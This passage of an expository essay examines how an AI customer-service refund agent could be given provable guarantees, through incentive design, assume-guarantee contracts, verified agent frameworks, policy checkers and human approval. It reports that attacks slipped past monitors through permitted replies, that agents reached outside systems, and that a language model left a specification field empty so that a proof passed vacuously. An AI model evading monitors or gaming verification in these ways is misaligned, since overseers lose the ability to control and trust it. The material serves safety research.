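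The mistakes did not harm most of these applicants. Hassidim and colleagues set aside earlier lists from people who applied twice, and estimated that between 3 and 10 of the remaining 130 lost a scholarship. Applicants whom no programme wanted were more than twice as likely to misreport, so some may have seen no point in ranking scholarships they would never get. But this does not explain every case. In a survey, the most common reasons for misreporting were slim chances and the belief that it would improve the chance of admission, which it cannot do under these rules.

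A laboratory experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, which Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed, supports the second explanation. Groups of four students ranked cash prizes whose values they all knew, and a random score determined who chose first. Even so, 29% of the rankings were out of order. The same student was about three times as likely to misreport with the lowest score as with the highest. These mistakes cost about a third of average earnings. *The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?*, by Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, reviews markets in several countries and finds that, as in the Israeli match, a substantial percentage of participants misreport under deferred acceptance.

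These applicants were educated, well informed and making an important decision, and the rules gave them the right incentive, yet a fifth of the relevant lists were wrong. A proof that assumes everyone follows their incentives does not cover the applicants who made those lists, and a fifth is far too many for R3.

The problem is more basic for R2. A customer who is owed £30 and pursues her own interests will not drop her claim because of a discouraging reply, unless claiming is more trouble than £30 is worth. Even a quite misleading agent therefore satisfies R2 under that assumption, because the assumption excludes the people R2 is meant to protect, those who would give up a valid claim when discouraged. They resemble the applicants who left a scholarship off their list because they thought their chances were slim. The shop would do better to change the rules so that it pays without waiting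 for a claim whenever its records show that a parcel never arrived. The agent then couldn't talk those customers out of claiming, though the change wouldn't help a customer whose parcel arrived with a broken cup in it.

### Obvious rules and stubborn players

One response to this evidence is to make it easier for people to recognise that truthfulness is their best strategy. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding what the item is worth to you is always best, but to see why, you have to compare your options separately for each set of bids the others might make. This is easier to see in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. If the item is worth £30 to you and the price is £20, leaving now gets you nothing, while staying in until £30 gets you nothing at worst.

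Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, wherever you might depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. The ascending auction meets this standard, but the sealed-bid one does not. *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* (Ashlagi and Gonczarowski, 2015) showed that deferred acceptance can be turned into an obviously strategy-proof mechanism only in special cases. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness* describes an experiment in which unfair assignments still occurred under a step-by-step design, even though its best strategy counts as obvious.

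A random audit fails Li's test at any rate below 100%, because the best result of a false claim is still £40 and the customer gets nothing for being honest. She has to weigh the gain against the risk, and she may misjudge them.

The other response is to accept that some people will ignore their incentives, and to limit the damage they can do. Researchers in distributed computing call an equilibrium (k, t)-robust if no group of up to k players can gain by deviating together, and up to t players can do anything without leaving the others worse off. The shop can borrow the second condition. At an audit rate of 45%, it pays 55% of false claims, so R3 still holds on average if about 1,800 customers cheat whatever it costs them. At 70%, the shop can tolerate about 3,300.

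This seems to me the most useful form of the argument for R3, since incentives deal with most customers and a worst-case allowance covers the rest. The shop still has to justify its value for t, and a larger allowance requires more audits. Honest customers are audited too, and some may give up when the agent asks them for photographs.

### When customers send software

Some customers may soon have their own language agents handle their claims, so it matters whether such agents follow incentives any better than people do. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a sealed-bid auction in which truthful bidding is always best, with 30 trials for each of two small models. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every time with both models, so checking only the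 outcomes would have missed this difference. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent could change how a company's negotiations work.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether Li's idea helps language models. They chose four older models that still make mistakes, including GPT-4o, and had them bid on items worth between $0 and $49. The models bid $2.67 below the true value on average in sealed-bid auctions, and about $0.50 below in ascending auctions. In deferred acceptance, they put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. This fell to 0.2% when the models were told briefly that a rejection only sends an applicant on to her next choice. Prompting the models to think about their opponents made their bids worse.

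More capable models were already close to truthful, which suggests that incentive proofs may come to fit software better than they fit people. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) adds theoretical support, arguing that general-purpose agents that reason well can move towards equilibrium as they play, without special training.

That would help the shop only if it had estimated the payoffs correctly. An agent that reliably pursues its owner's interests will stop filing false claims when they are unprofitable. But if a new account costs £10 instead of £60, the agent may work out that false claims are profitable, and every customer with the same software could find out at once.

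## Rules and institutions as the assumption

A proof can use people's duties as its environment assumption. A shop cannot know how many of its customers will lie about a parcel, but it knows that they must not. Drivers rely on the same kind of knowledge when they cross a junction at a green light. They don't predict what each stranger will do, because the law sets out what the stranger has to do. A proof based on such duties shows that nothing goes wrong as long as everybody keeps the rules, so if something does go wrong, somebody has broken a rule.

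Duties are easier to find out than habits or motives because an authority has usually written them down. Introducing an AI agent doesn't change them either. False claims are just as illegal after the shop installs its agent, even if customers start making more of them. Assuming that people fulfil their duties also excludes much of the behaviour that makes a worst-case filter so cautious, but the assumption fails when people break the rules.

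### Promises that rely on each other

Engineers call such an arrangement an assume-guarantee contract. Each party guarantees something about its own behaviour and assumes something about everyone else's. In the shop, the manager promises to check each order before approving a refund, assuming the agent shows her the right order. The agent promises to pay only the refunds she approves, assuming her approvals are genuine.

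Reasoning from two promises that depend on each other can look circular. The proof avoids circularity by going one step at a time. Each party must keep its promise at the next step if the others have kept theirs so far. If a promise is broken, some party broke its promise first, and that party cannot excuse itself by pointing to an earlier breach.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known contract of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start with a car in the middle of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. It cannot protect itself if the others steer into it, and it can only rule out being in that position by staying parked. Because they could not guarantee that a self-driving car would never be in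 a collision, they set out to prove that it would never cause one.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" bases its model on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The paper reduces this duty to five rules. A driver must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on right of way, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid a crash if that is possible without causing another.

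The rule about the car in front becomes a formula. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes up to ρ seconds to respond and may meanwhile accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b or harder. The front car, at speed v_f, brakes at B at most. The safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is how far the front car travels before it stops. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s² as example values. For two cars at 20 m/s and a response time of 0.5 s, the distance is

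10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m,

or about two seconds' driving.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake as the formula assumes. The software that normally drives the car can be arbitrarily complex, because a safety filter can start the braking when the gap is about to become too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof, in KeYmaera X, that cars following one another under these rules do not collide.

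Hasuo points out that a contract needs one proof that the car avoids a collision if the others behave responsibly, and another that the car itself behaves responsibly, so that the others can rely on it. He can offer only an informal argument for the second, because the five rules are not exact mathematical statements. Each proof also covers just one kind of traffic situation, and there are a great many kinds.

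He considers a world without accidents unrealistic, since human drivers may break the rules. The contract is still useful after a crash for identifying who broke it. Manufacturers want this clarity because they do not currently know which accidents they will have to pay for.

### How hard may the car in front brake?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit B, and that the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. A higher B covers more cars but requires larger gaps. They want regulators to set such values, which would determine what drivers may assume about one another.

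| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1.5 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| No limit | 65 m |

A rear car that keeps the 40 m gap and does only what the formula requires will hit the front car at about 6 m/s if the front car brakes at 10 m/s². Blame is hard to assign, because a driver who brakes as hard as possible to avoid a child has done nothing wrong. B is therefore more a prediction about brakes and drivers than a duty, although the rest of the contract is about obligations.

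The engineering association IEEE deals with these predictions in its standard 2846, published in 2022. The standard requires developers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour by other road users. IEEE's *Overview of IEEE 2846* (2022) defines this as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several traffic situations, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit, such as the braking of a vehicle ahead or the speed of a pedestrian crossing the road. It also allows for people who break the rules, including pedestrians who cross against the signal and drivers who ignore right of way.

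The standard leaves developers to choose the numbers in its assumptions. In early 2022 its working group knew of only two such assumptions in regulations. One, from a German rule, was that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Research was little help to the group in choosing other values, because published maximum speeds for pedestrians ranged from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s for running. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) now offers guidance on choosing and validating values.

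A limit based only on measurement can be dangerous. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, taking the most extreme observed value as the limit. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the vehicle in front never braked harder than about 2 m/s², because nobody happened to make an emergency stop during the recordings. A designer who used that figure at 20 m/s would arrive at the 1.5 m gap in the table.

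Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, object that any assumed limit on how hard the front car can brake may usually hold, but not always. Some owners fit better brakes and tyres, and the rear car's own brakes can be wet or worn. For two cars at 25 m/s, the safe following distances they calculated ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each car could brake. A car that always kept the longest distance would be useless. They suggest dividing driving conditions into narrow classes, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety separately for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised its conditions correctly, which is easier to work on but does not go away.

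They also found a flaw in the original formula, in work that Mobileye's owner, Intel, supported. The formula compares only where the two cars stop. If the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point can be behind the front car's even though the two would have collided before stopping. In the table's top row, the uncorrected formula gives a gap of zero.

Drivers also often break the rules they have. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote German rules for dual carriageways in temporal logic and checked recordings of merging traffic against them. Drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China, and roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. These figures depend on thresholds the researchers chose, such as a reaction time of one second.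 Even so, the rules would predict drivers' behaviour poorly. Traffic keeps moving despite the violations because following too closely leads to a crash only if the car in front also brakes hard at that moment.

### The client that reads twice

Software libraries have clearer contracts than roads do. A library is a collection of functions for other programs to call, and its documentation specifies how they may call them. But *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent proofs about open-source libraries left out most of the permitted uses. The proofs reused small test programs that developers had written to feed random data into each library. Such a program typically makes its calls in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order.

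Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The test program reads only once, and the proof succeeds. But the library checks the length of each request against the total size of the data instead of the amount left to read. A client that reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then requests 40 more receives 16 bytes from beyond the end. This is a correct use of the function, which is meant to be called repeatedly.

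Lim and colleagues' remedy is a test program that can make any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. The rules forbid, for example, reading from a stream that is not open. A proof about this test program holds for every program that uses the library and follows its rules. AI agents extracted the rules from code and documentation for 29 libraries, and people reviewed the results. The new test programs call 89.3% of a library's functions on average, compared with 22.1% for the old ones. Lim and colleagues have not yet proved anything about the new programs, which will be harder because the proofs must handle sequences of any length. They have published the programs as a challenge for others, and running them as tests has already exposed new bugs.

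The refund software could contain the same mistake. Suppose it checks each refund against the full price of the order instead of the amount not yet refunded. A customer with a £64 order gets £40 back for one fault and later asks for £40 for another. Both requests pass the check, and she receives £80. A second claim breaks no rule, so a proof that covered only one claim per order would miss the mistake.

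A full list of permitted uses is much harder to write for a customer than for a client program. Lim and colleagues had to leave out three libraries. One was really an application that no other program calls, so it had no well-defined set of legal call sequences. The other two had more than 2,000 functions each, too many for anyone to review the result properly. Both problems arise with customers. There is no documentation of what they may type or in what order, and a customer may claim, withdraw, ask about delivery and claim again. Nearly everything is permitted apart from lying and a few other abuses, so the list excludes little. A manager's list is short enough to write down: she may open a request, look at the order, ask for more information, approve or refuse, and she must not approve refunds on her own purchases.

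### Turning laws into logic

Researchers have tried to write laws in logic for decades, beginning with statutes such as the British Nationality Act. Some of this work uses deontic logic, which separates what people ought to do from what they do. If a driver fails to stop, deontic logic can express that she broke a duty, whereas a proof that assumed she would stop does not cover that case. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses such a logic to express the obligations and permissions in RSS.

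In *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023), Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center report one of the more detailed attempts to formalise legal rules. With a law firm and a car manufacturer, they reviewed more than 160 German traffic rules that matter on motorways and formalised 111 of them. Most of the rest only define terms. The formal version was complete for 62% of the 111. The others depend on terms that the team could define only in part or not at all, and about half of those terms are vague legal concepts.

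Westhofen and colleagues handled vagueness by writing each rule twice, once to detect certain compliance and once to detect certain violation. German law requires drivers, for example, to "generally" keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead. A driver certainly complies if she keeps that distance whenever she is not in a convoy. She certainly violates the rule if she is too close, outside a convoy and faster than 10 m/s. If she is too close at 5 m/s as a queue moves off, neither version applies and a lawyer has to decide. Westhofen and colleagues conclude that automated checks of traffic law will never agree perfectly with a lawyer's judgement. They aim for a system that classifies a manoeuvre as lawful only when a lawyer would too.

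*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic instead, in which a statement can be partly true. This suits vague words, but somebody still has to decide what degree of truth is enough. Sometimes the law itself is unclear. Esterle and colleagues found that German law gives traffic on the main carriageway right of way but also requires drivers to let cars in alternately where a lane ends, and does not specify which rule prevails.

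Exceptions cause as much trouble as vague words. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) write rules in the form "when … then … unless", which lawyers and ethicists can read and programs can check. One rule requires a care robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but if the person does not agree, it bans the call for four minutes. Another requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Checking tools found that the rules conflict if the alarm goes off just after a person has refused help. They also found that the robot would never call for someone unconscious, who cannot agree. In the repaired rule, the ban lasts one minute and applies only to a person who responds, so the robot must be able to tell whether a person is responding.

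The tools can find such a fault only if someone has stated that the robot must be able to summon help in that situation. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they regard deciding when a list of exceptions is long enough as an open problem. Their rules also apply only to the robot, so they supply guarantees about its behavior but not the assumptions a proof may make about the people around it.

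### What the shop could assume

The shop could write down several duties for the people its agent deals with.

| Duty | How the shop might notice a breach | What it contributes to a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Customers describe faults truthfully | An audit, or a returned item with nothing wrong with it | All of R3 |
| Customers claim only once for each fault | Comparing new claims with past payments | Part of R3 |
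| Managers check the order before approving | Approvals within seconds; a colleague rechecks a sample | Nothing for R1, which requires only the approval |
| Managers keep their passwords secret | Approvals while the manager is on holiday | R1's premise that approvals are genuine |

The top row shows that assuming honesty achieves little for R3, the limit on fraud. R3 limits how often customers break a duty, so if the proof assumes that they never do, R3 follows even for an agent that pays every claim it receives. If 2,000 customers then lie and get £40 each, the shop loses £80,000, or 2% of its sales, and the theorem is still correct. Under the contract, the 2,000 customers are to blame, but recovering £40 from each would probably cost more than £40.

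Assigning blame also requires noticing the breach. A crash is hard to miss, and recorded speeds and distances can show which driver broke the rules. But a successful lie about a parcel looks exactly like an honest claim, so without an audit the shop never learns which of the claims it paid were false.

For R2, the shop can't assume any duty on the customer's part, because a customer who gives up after reading a discouraging reply has broken no rule. All the obligations fall on the agent. The shop could write the rule twice, once to identify replies that certainly mislead and once to identify replies that certainly don't. The first version would cover telling a customer with a valid claim that she has none, and the second would cover the shop's approved texts. A colleague would check everything in between. Both versions govern only what the agent writes, so a customer may still misread an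 honest reply and drop her claim. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a careful driver to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, but the shop has no formula like theirs for how much clearer a reply must be to allow for a tired reader.

Duties are most useful when managers hold them, because the shop can train managers, keep records of what they do and dismiss those who break the rules. Blame then gives managers a reason to comply, and the shop can use it to decide whether to fix the agent or change how its staff work. But blame doesn't recover a £400 refund approved with a stolen password, and since the manager works for the shop, the shop bears the loss whoever was at fault. The shop doesn't need to assume that anyone will do their duty where its own software can prevent a breach, for example by refusing to pay the same claim twice.

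## Proofs that stop at the software boundary

A shop can program its software to block a second payment on the same claim, whoever the customer is. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes basing a whole safety guarantee on such checks. An AI agent affects the world only through actions that an ordinary program carries out for it, such as sending a payment or changing a file. If engineers can prove what that program will and won't carry out, they don't need a model of the customers or of the language model.

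### An AI that may request anything

Most agents run inside an agentic framework, a program that passes the language model's requests to tools and returns the results. Moon and Varshney verify this framework, treating the language model as a procedure with unknown contents that may request any action at any time, which verification engineers call a havoc oracle. The only restriction is the interface, which defines the available kinds of action and the form each must take. The same proof therefore covers a careless model, a hijacked one and a far more capable one. Unlike a safety filter, the proof doesn't depend on predicting where a conversation is heading.

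The proof uses two descriptions of the framework: a short specification and a detailed implementation. In both, an action a in state s produces an event e, which is whatever leaves the software, and a new state s′. A rejected action produces an event with no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable. The theorem has three premises:

1. Every step of the specification satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
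2. The implementation refines the specification. The two start in matching states, and every step the implementation can take corresponds to a step of the specification with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state.
3. Whenever a step of the specification is acceptable, so is the matching step of the implementation.

Every step of every run of the implementation therefore satisfies the policy, no matter what chooses the actions. Moon and Varshney prove this by feeding both descriptions the same actions and matching the two step by step.

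The theorem concerns events in the model. To apply it to a running system, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the modelled interface. Bugs in the operating system or hardware can break this assumption, so Moon and Varshney also recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. The assumption failed in July 2026, when supposedly isolated AI agents reached an outside company's systems, according to the evaluation organisation METR (2026).

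Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that an agent can read files only inside its assigned folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, which also compiles the verified program into the Python code that runs.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and one test exposed a weakness in this approach. The agent in that test read documents from an approved list, but the specification template had a field only for tool calls. A language model with access to the agent's code left that field empty. The property "every tool call is on the approved list" then held because the specification recorded no tool calls. Dafny accepted the proof, and three automatic checks of the specification's quality missed the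 problem. The shop would make the same mistake if it proved that every refund in a log had an approval when its payment software never wrote to the log.

### Proving R1

R1 forbids refunds above £100 without a manager's approval. If the software checked each payment separately, the agent could split £180 into two payments of £90, so the software should check the total for each order. Let T be the amount the shop has already refunded on an order, and x the further amount, greater than zero, that the agent asks to pay. Let M be the highest total that a manager has approved for the order, or zero if there is no approval. The software pays only if

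T + x ≤ max(100, M),

and then adds x to T.

The invariant is T ≤ max(100, M). It holds at the start, when T is zero. Replies, order look-ups and requests for approval don't change T, and a manager's approval can only raise M. The software sends a payment of x only if the new total, T + x, is within the limit. The invariant therefore holds after every possible action, so the refunds on an order never exceed £100 unless a manager has approved the total.

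The proof doesn't depend on what customers write. Copying an old approval doesn't help an attacker either, because an approval for £400 still permits only £400 in total. But the proof depends on three premises about the shop's systems: only this software can send refunds, only managers can change M, and the software updates T before it checks the next request. The third premise fails if two £90 requests arrive together and the software checks both against a total of zero.

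### Enforcing a shop's policy

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a checker that prevents this kind of error by recording a payment as pending before sending it. They tested it on a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. They wrote 45 rules in Lean to cover the parts of each company's policy that software can enforce. A rule can refer to earlier events, such as the customer confirming this exact exchange. If the data for a rule are missing, the checker refuses the action.

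Agents running on five language models carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbid without the checker, and none with it. When the checker also reported which rule the agent had broken, the agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the checker, a difference that could be due to chance. The rules have to be fairly detailed to keep the drop in completed tasks this small. On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues used a policy that let agents read records but change nothing. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

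Simple checks can even make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which blocking a forbidden action raised the success rate, because the action would have changed the database in a way that prevented the agent from finishing its task.

Other monitors control the flow of information. *ConfGuard* (2026) summarises two of them. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from, which could prevent a payment to an account number taken from a customer's message. Progent gives an agent only the privileges that its task requires. ConfGuard itself is for agents that maintain industrial machines. It rejects values inconsistent with a calibrated physical model of the machine, but the shop has no such model to check a customer's story about a broken cup against.

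All these monitors depend on information about what an action will do. This is easy to get for "refund £40 on this order" but hard for agents that type commands into a terminal, because the command often does not show what it will affect. For such agents, *Tether* (2026) separates the program that infers a command's effects from the verified program that enforces the policy. A wrong inference can still let a forbidden action through. Moon and Varshney warn that if an interface includes a general-purpose command line, the guarantee covers only what can be guaranteed about the command line.

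### When the software has to guess

Some rules depend on judgements that software often gets wrong, such as whether a file contains personal data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely an action is to break a rule when such judgements are uncertain.

In their example, an agent runs file A through a tool that removes sensitive data, merges the result with file B and emails it to another company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data and file B has a 20% chance. The tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance that sensitive data from A survives is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the chance of a leak from either file is

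0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%.

But the tool may fail on the kind of data that A contains. The chance that A is sensitive and the tool fails can then be as high as 10%. If A and B never leak on the same occasion, the two risks add up to 10% + 20% = 30%. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop this email under the worst-case calculation but send it under the one that assumes independence.

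The exact worst case takes too long to calculate for complicated runs, because the number of combinations doubles with every uncertain fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a faster calculation and prove that its answer is never below the true worst case. They tested it on recorded command-line sessions, using randomly generated probabilities and leaving out sessions too complex for the exact calculation. The table gives the results on one benchmark when the monitor had to block any action with a worst-case risk above 20%.

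| Method | Unsafe actions it blocked | Blocked actions that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' bound | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97.9% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 60.0% | 100% |
| A yes-or-no decision on each fact | 71.6% | 98.6% |

The new method took 0.2 seconds on average and Praline took one second. The 60% figure makes independence look worse than it is, because the simulation drew each probability from anywhere within a range. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues used the top of each range instead, assuming independence blocked 95.8% of unsafe actions. An action counted as unsafe if the exact calculation put its risk above 20%, so the experiment tests the arithmetic and does not measure how many real leaks the method would prevent.

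The bound becomes useless over long runs. If each of 100 replies has a 1% chance of revealing another customer's address, the worst-case chance of at least one leak is 100%, compared with 63% if the errors are independent. The method also assumes that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail. That would be risky for a classifier that reads customers' messages, because a customer can reword a message until it passes.

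The shop might try to cover R2 with a classifier that detects misleading replies. A proof that relies on the classifier would need an upper limit on how often it fails. Solko-Breslin and colleagues estimate such limits from examples with known answers. For R2, those answers would have to include what customers understood and did after reading each reply, so the shop would again have to measure how people respond.

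### What permitted actions can do

A proof at the boundary does not cover R2 or R3, for different reasons. R2 forbids the agent to talk customers out of valid claims, but the agent does this by sending a message, which it has to be allowed to do. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their method because these depend on what the words mean. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks that worked through the text of a reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel conversations with the checker and 41.0% without it. The monitor in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) stopped every attack that needed a forbidden action, but it also missed some attacks, all of which falsified the content of something the agent was allowed to write. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 156 attempts with one language model and 12 of 156 with another.

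R3 limits fraud over a year, but each fraudulent refund can look acceptable when the software checks it. Suppose again that the shop sells 100,000 orders at £40 each. Every refund is well under £100, so R1 never requires approval. If all 92,000 customers without a valid claim lied and the agent paid them, the shop would lose £3.68 million without breaking R1.

### The manager who approves everything

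Larger refunds need approval, but a manager who clicks "approve" every time still satisfies R1, so the protection R1 gives depends on how carefully people review agents' requests.

The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that used to ask its users before running most commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a manager spending her employer's money. Anthropic also reported these results to explain why it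 was replacing human approval with the classifier. Still, its figures from real use also suggest that people approve requests out of habit, since users approve 97% of requests to run something but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

People without a software background do better, but not well enough for a guarantee. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of those seven, or 32% excluding a harmless-looking call to the airport. Other participants first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds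 of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked them about.

Reviewers often don't realize they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked an agent's programming work. Their success at finding hidden defects varied widely from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not noticeably more accurate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

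Asking the manager less often should help, and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends a fixed limit on the number of approval requests. The shop could also add invented false claims to her queue and count how many she approves. She could then be treated as another unreliable detector with a measured failure rate. Adding a second manager helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of false claims, both miss 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if the same forged photographs fool them both.

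### Harm compared with what?

If software could recognise harm itself, the shop could forbid harmful actions at the boundary and cover R2 directly. Several researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for this.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. If U measures how good an outcome is for her, the harm is the average of

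max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome)).

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. The first treatment harms nobody, but the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the people it kills would have lived without it. Survival figures alone cannot distinguish the treatments. They also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the system retrains.

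The shop's randomised comparison of replies can therefore miss harm. Suppose 12% of customers drop valid claims after a neutral reply, and 12% also do so after a new one. The new reply may have no effect on anybody, or it may encourage all the customers who would have given up and discourage an equal number who would have persisted. The comparison gives the same result in both cases, but the new reply harms nobody in the first case and 12 customers in a hundred in the second, which R2 forbids.

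Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, set out in detail a definition like the one Dalrymple and colleagues sketch. It compares the outcome with a default level of well-being instead of with the result of a default action. Their notion of cause covers cases in which the harm would have happened anyway. For example, a man dies of a heart attack an instant before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack killed him, even though a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened shows no harm. Likewise, if the agent talks a customer out of her claim, it causes her loss even if a computer fault would have deleted the claim an hour later.

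The two groups disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' definition finds no harm when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, because the default action is what the doctor did. Richens and colleagues reply that their critics' definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is practical to calculate only in simple cases. Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the right default level. In their example, getting no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not where nobody expects to tip. The shop's default could be the £30 a customer is owed, or what she would have got from the old telephone line, where she might have given up after half an hour on hold. An agent that discourages a few people could be harmful by the first standard but an improvement by the second.

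Under either definition, harm can't be checked at the software boundary, because it depends on what the customer would have done after a different reply. That information isn't in the action, the payment records or anything else the software can check.

### Substitutes for harm

Designers therefore use features of actions that tend to go with harm. Anthropic's classifier looks for commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems outside the user's own, and Yan's categories are spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Even these features are hard to recognise automatically. When Yan had a language model assign tools to categories from their descriptions, a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered, while blocking 4% that it should not. For the shop, the larger problem is that a discouraging reply and a helpful one both count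 as "sending".

A substitute designed for one requirement can do better. R3 allows fewer than 1,000 fraudulent refunds among 100,000 orders, so the shop could program its software to pay at most 999 refunds a year without an audit. R3 then holds however many customers cheat and whatever their motives, but the proof depends on the audits exposing every lie. When nobody cheats, the agent still has to audit 7,001 of the 8,000 valid claims. This costs about £56,000, nearly twice as much as auditing 45% of claims to deter fraud.

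For R2, the shop could require every reply to a customer with an open claim to include a fixed sentence stating how much she is owed and how to get it. Software can enforce this, but the agent could still write something misleading in the next sentence. A stricter rule would limit the agent to the twenty approved replies. "Send reply 7" would then be an action like any other, and the shop could prove that customers who are deciding whether to claim see only texts it has tested. Moon and Varshney make the same point about interfaces in general, that the guarantee is stronger when the agent can do fewer things. But a customer with an unusual problem, such as a parcel containing somebody else's order, would have to wait for a member of staff.

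## Guarantees from sampled and simulated interaction

A shop that wants its agent to write freely can test the agent without listing what customers might type or explaining why they give up. The shop lets the agent hold a few thousand conversations, counts those that break a requirement, and uses statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often this will happen in further conversations of the same kind. The method can even cover R2, the rule against talking customers out of valid claims, as long as somebody can recognise a failure afterwards, for example by phoning the customer.

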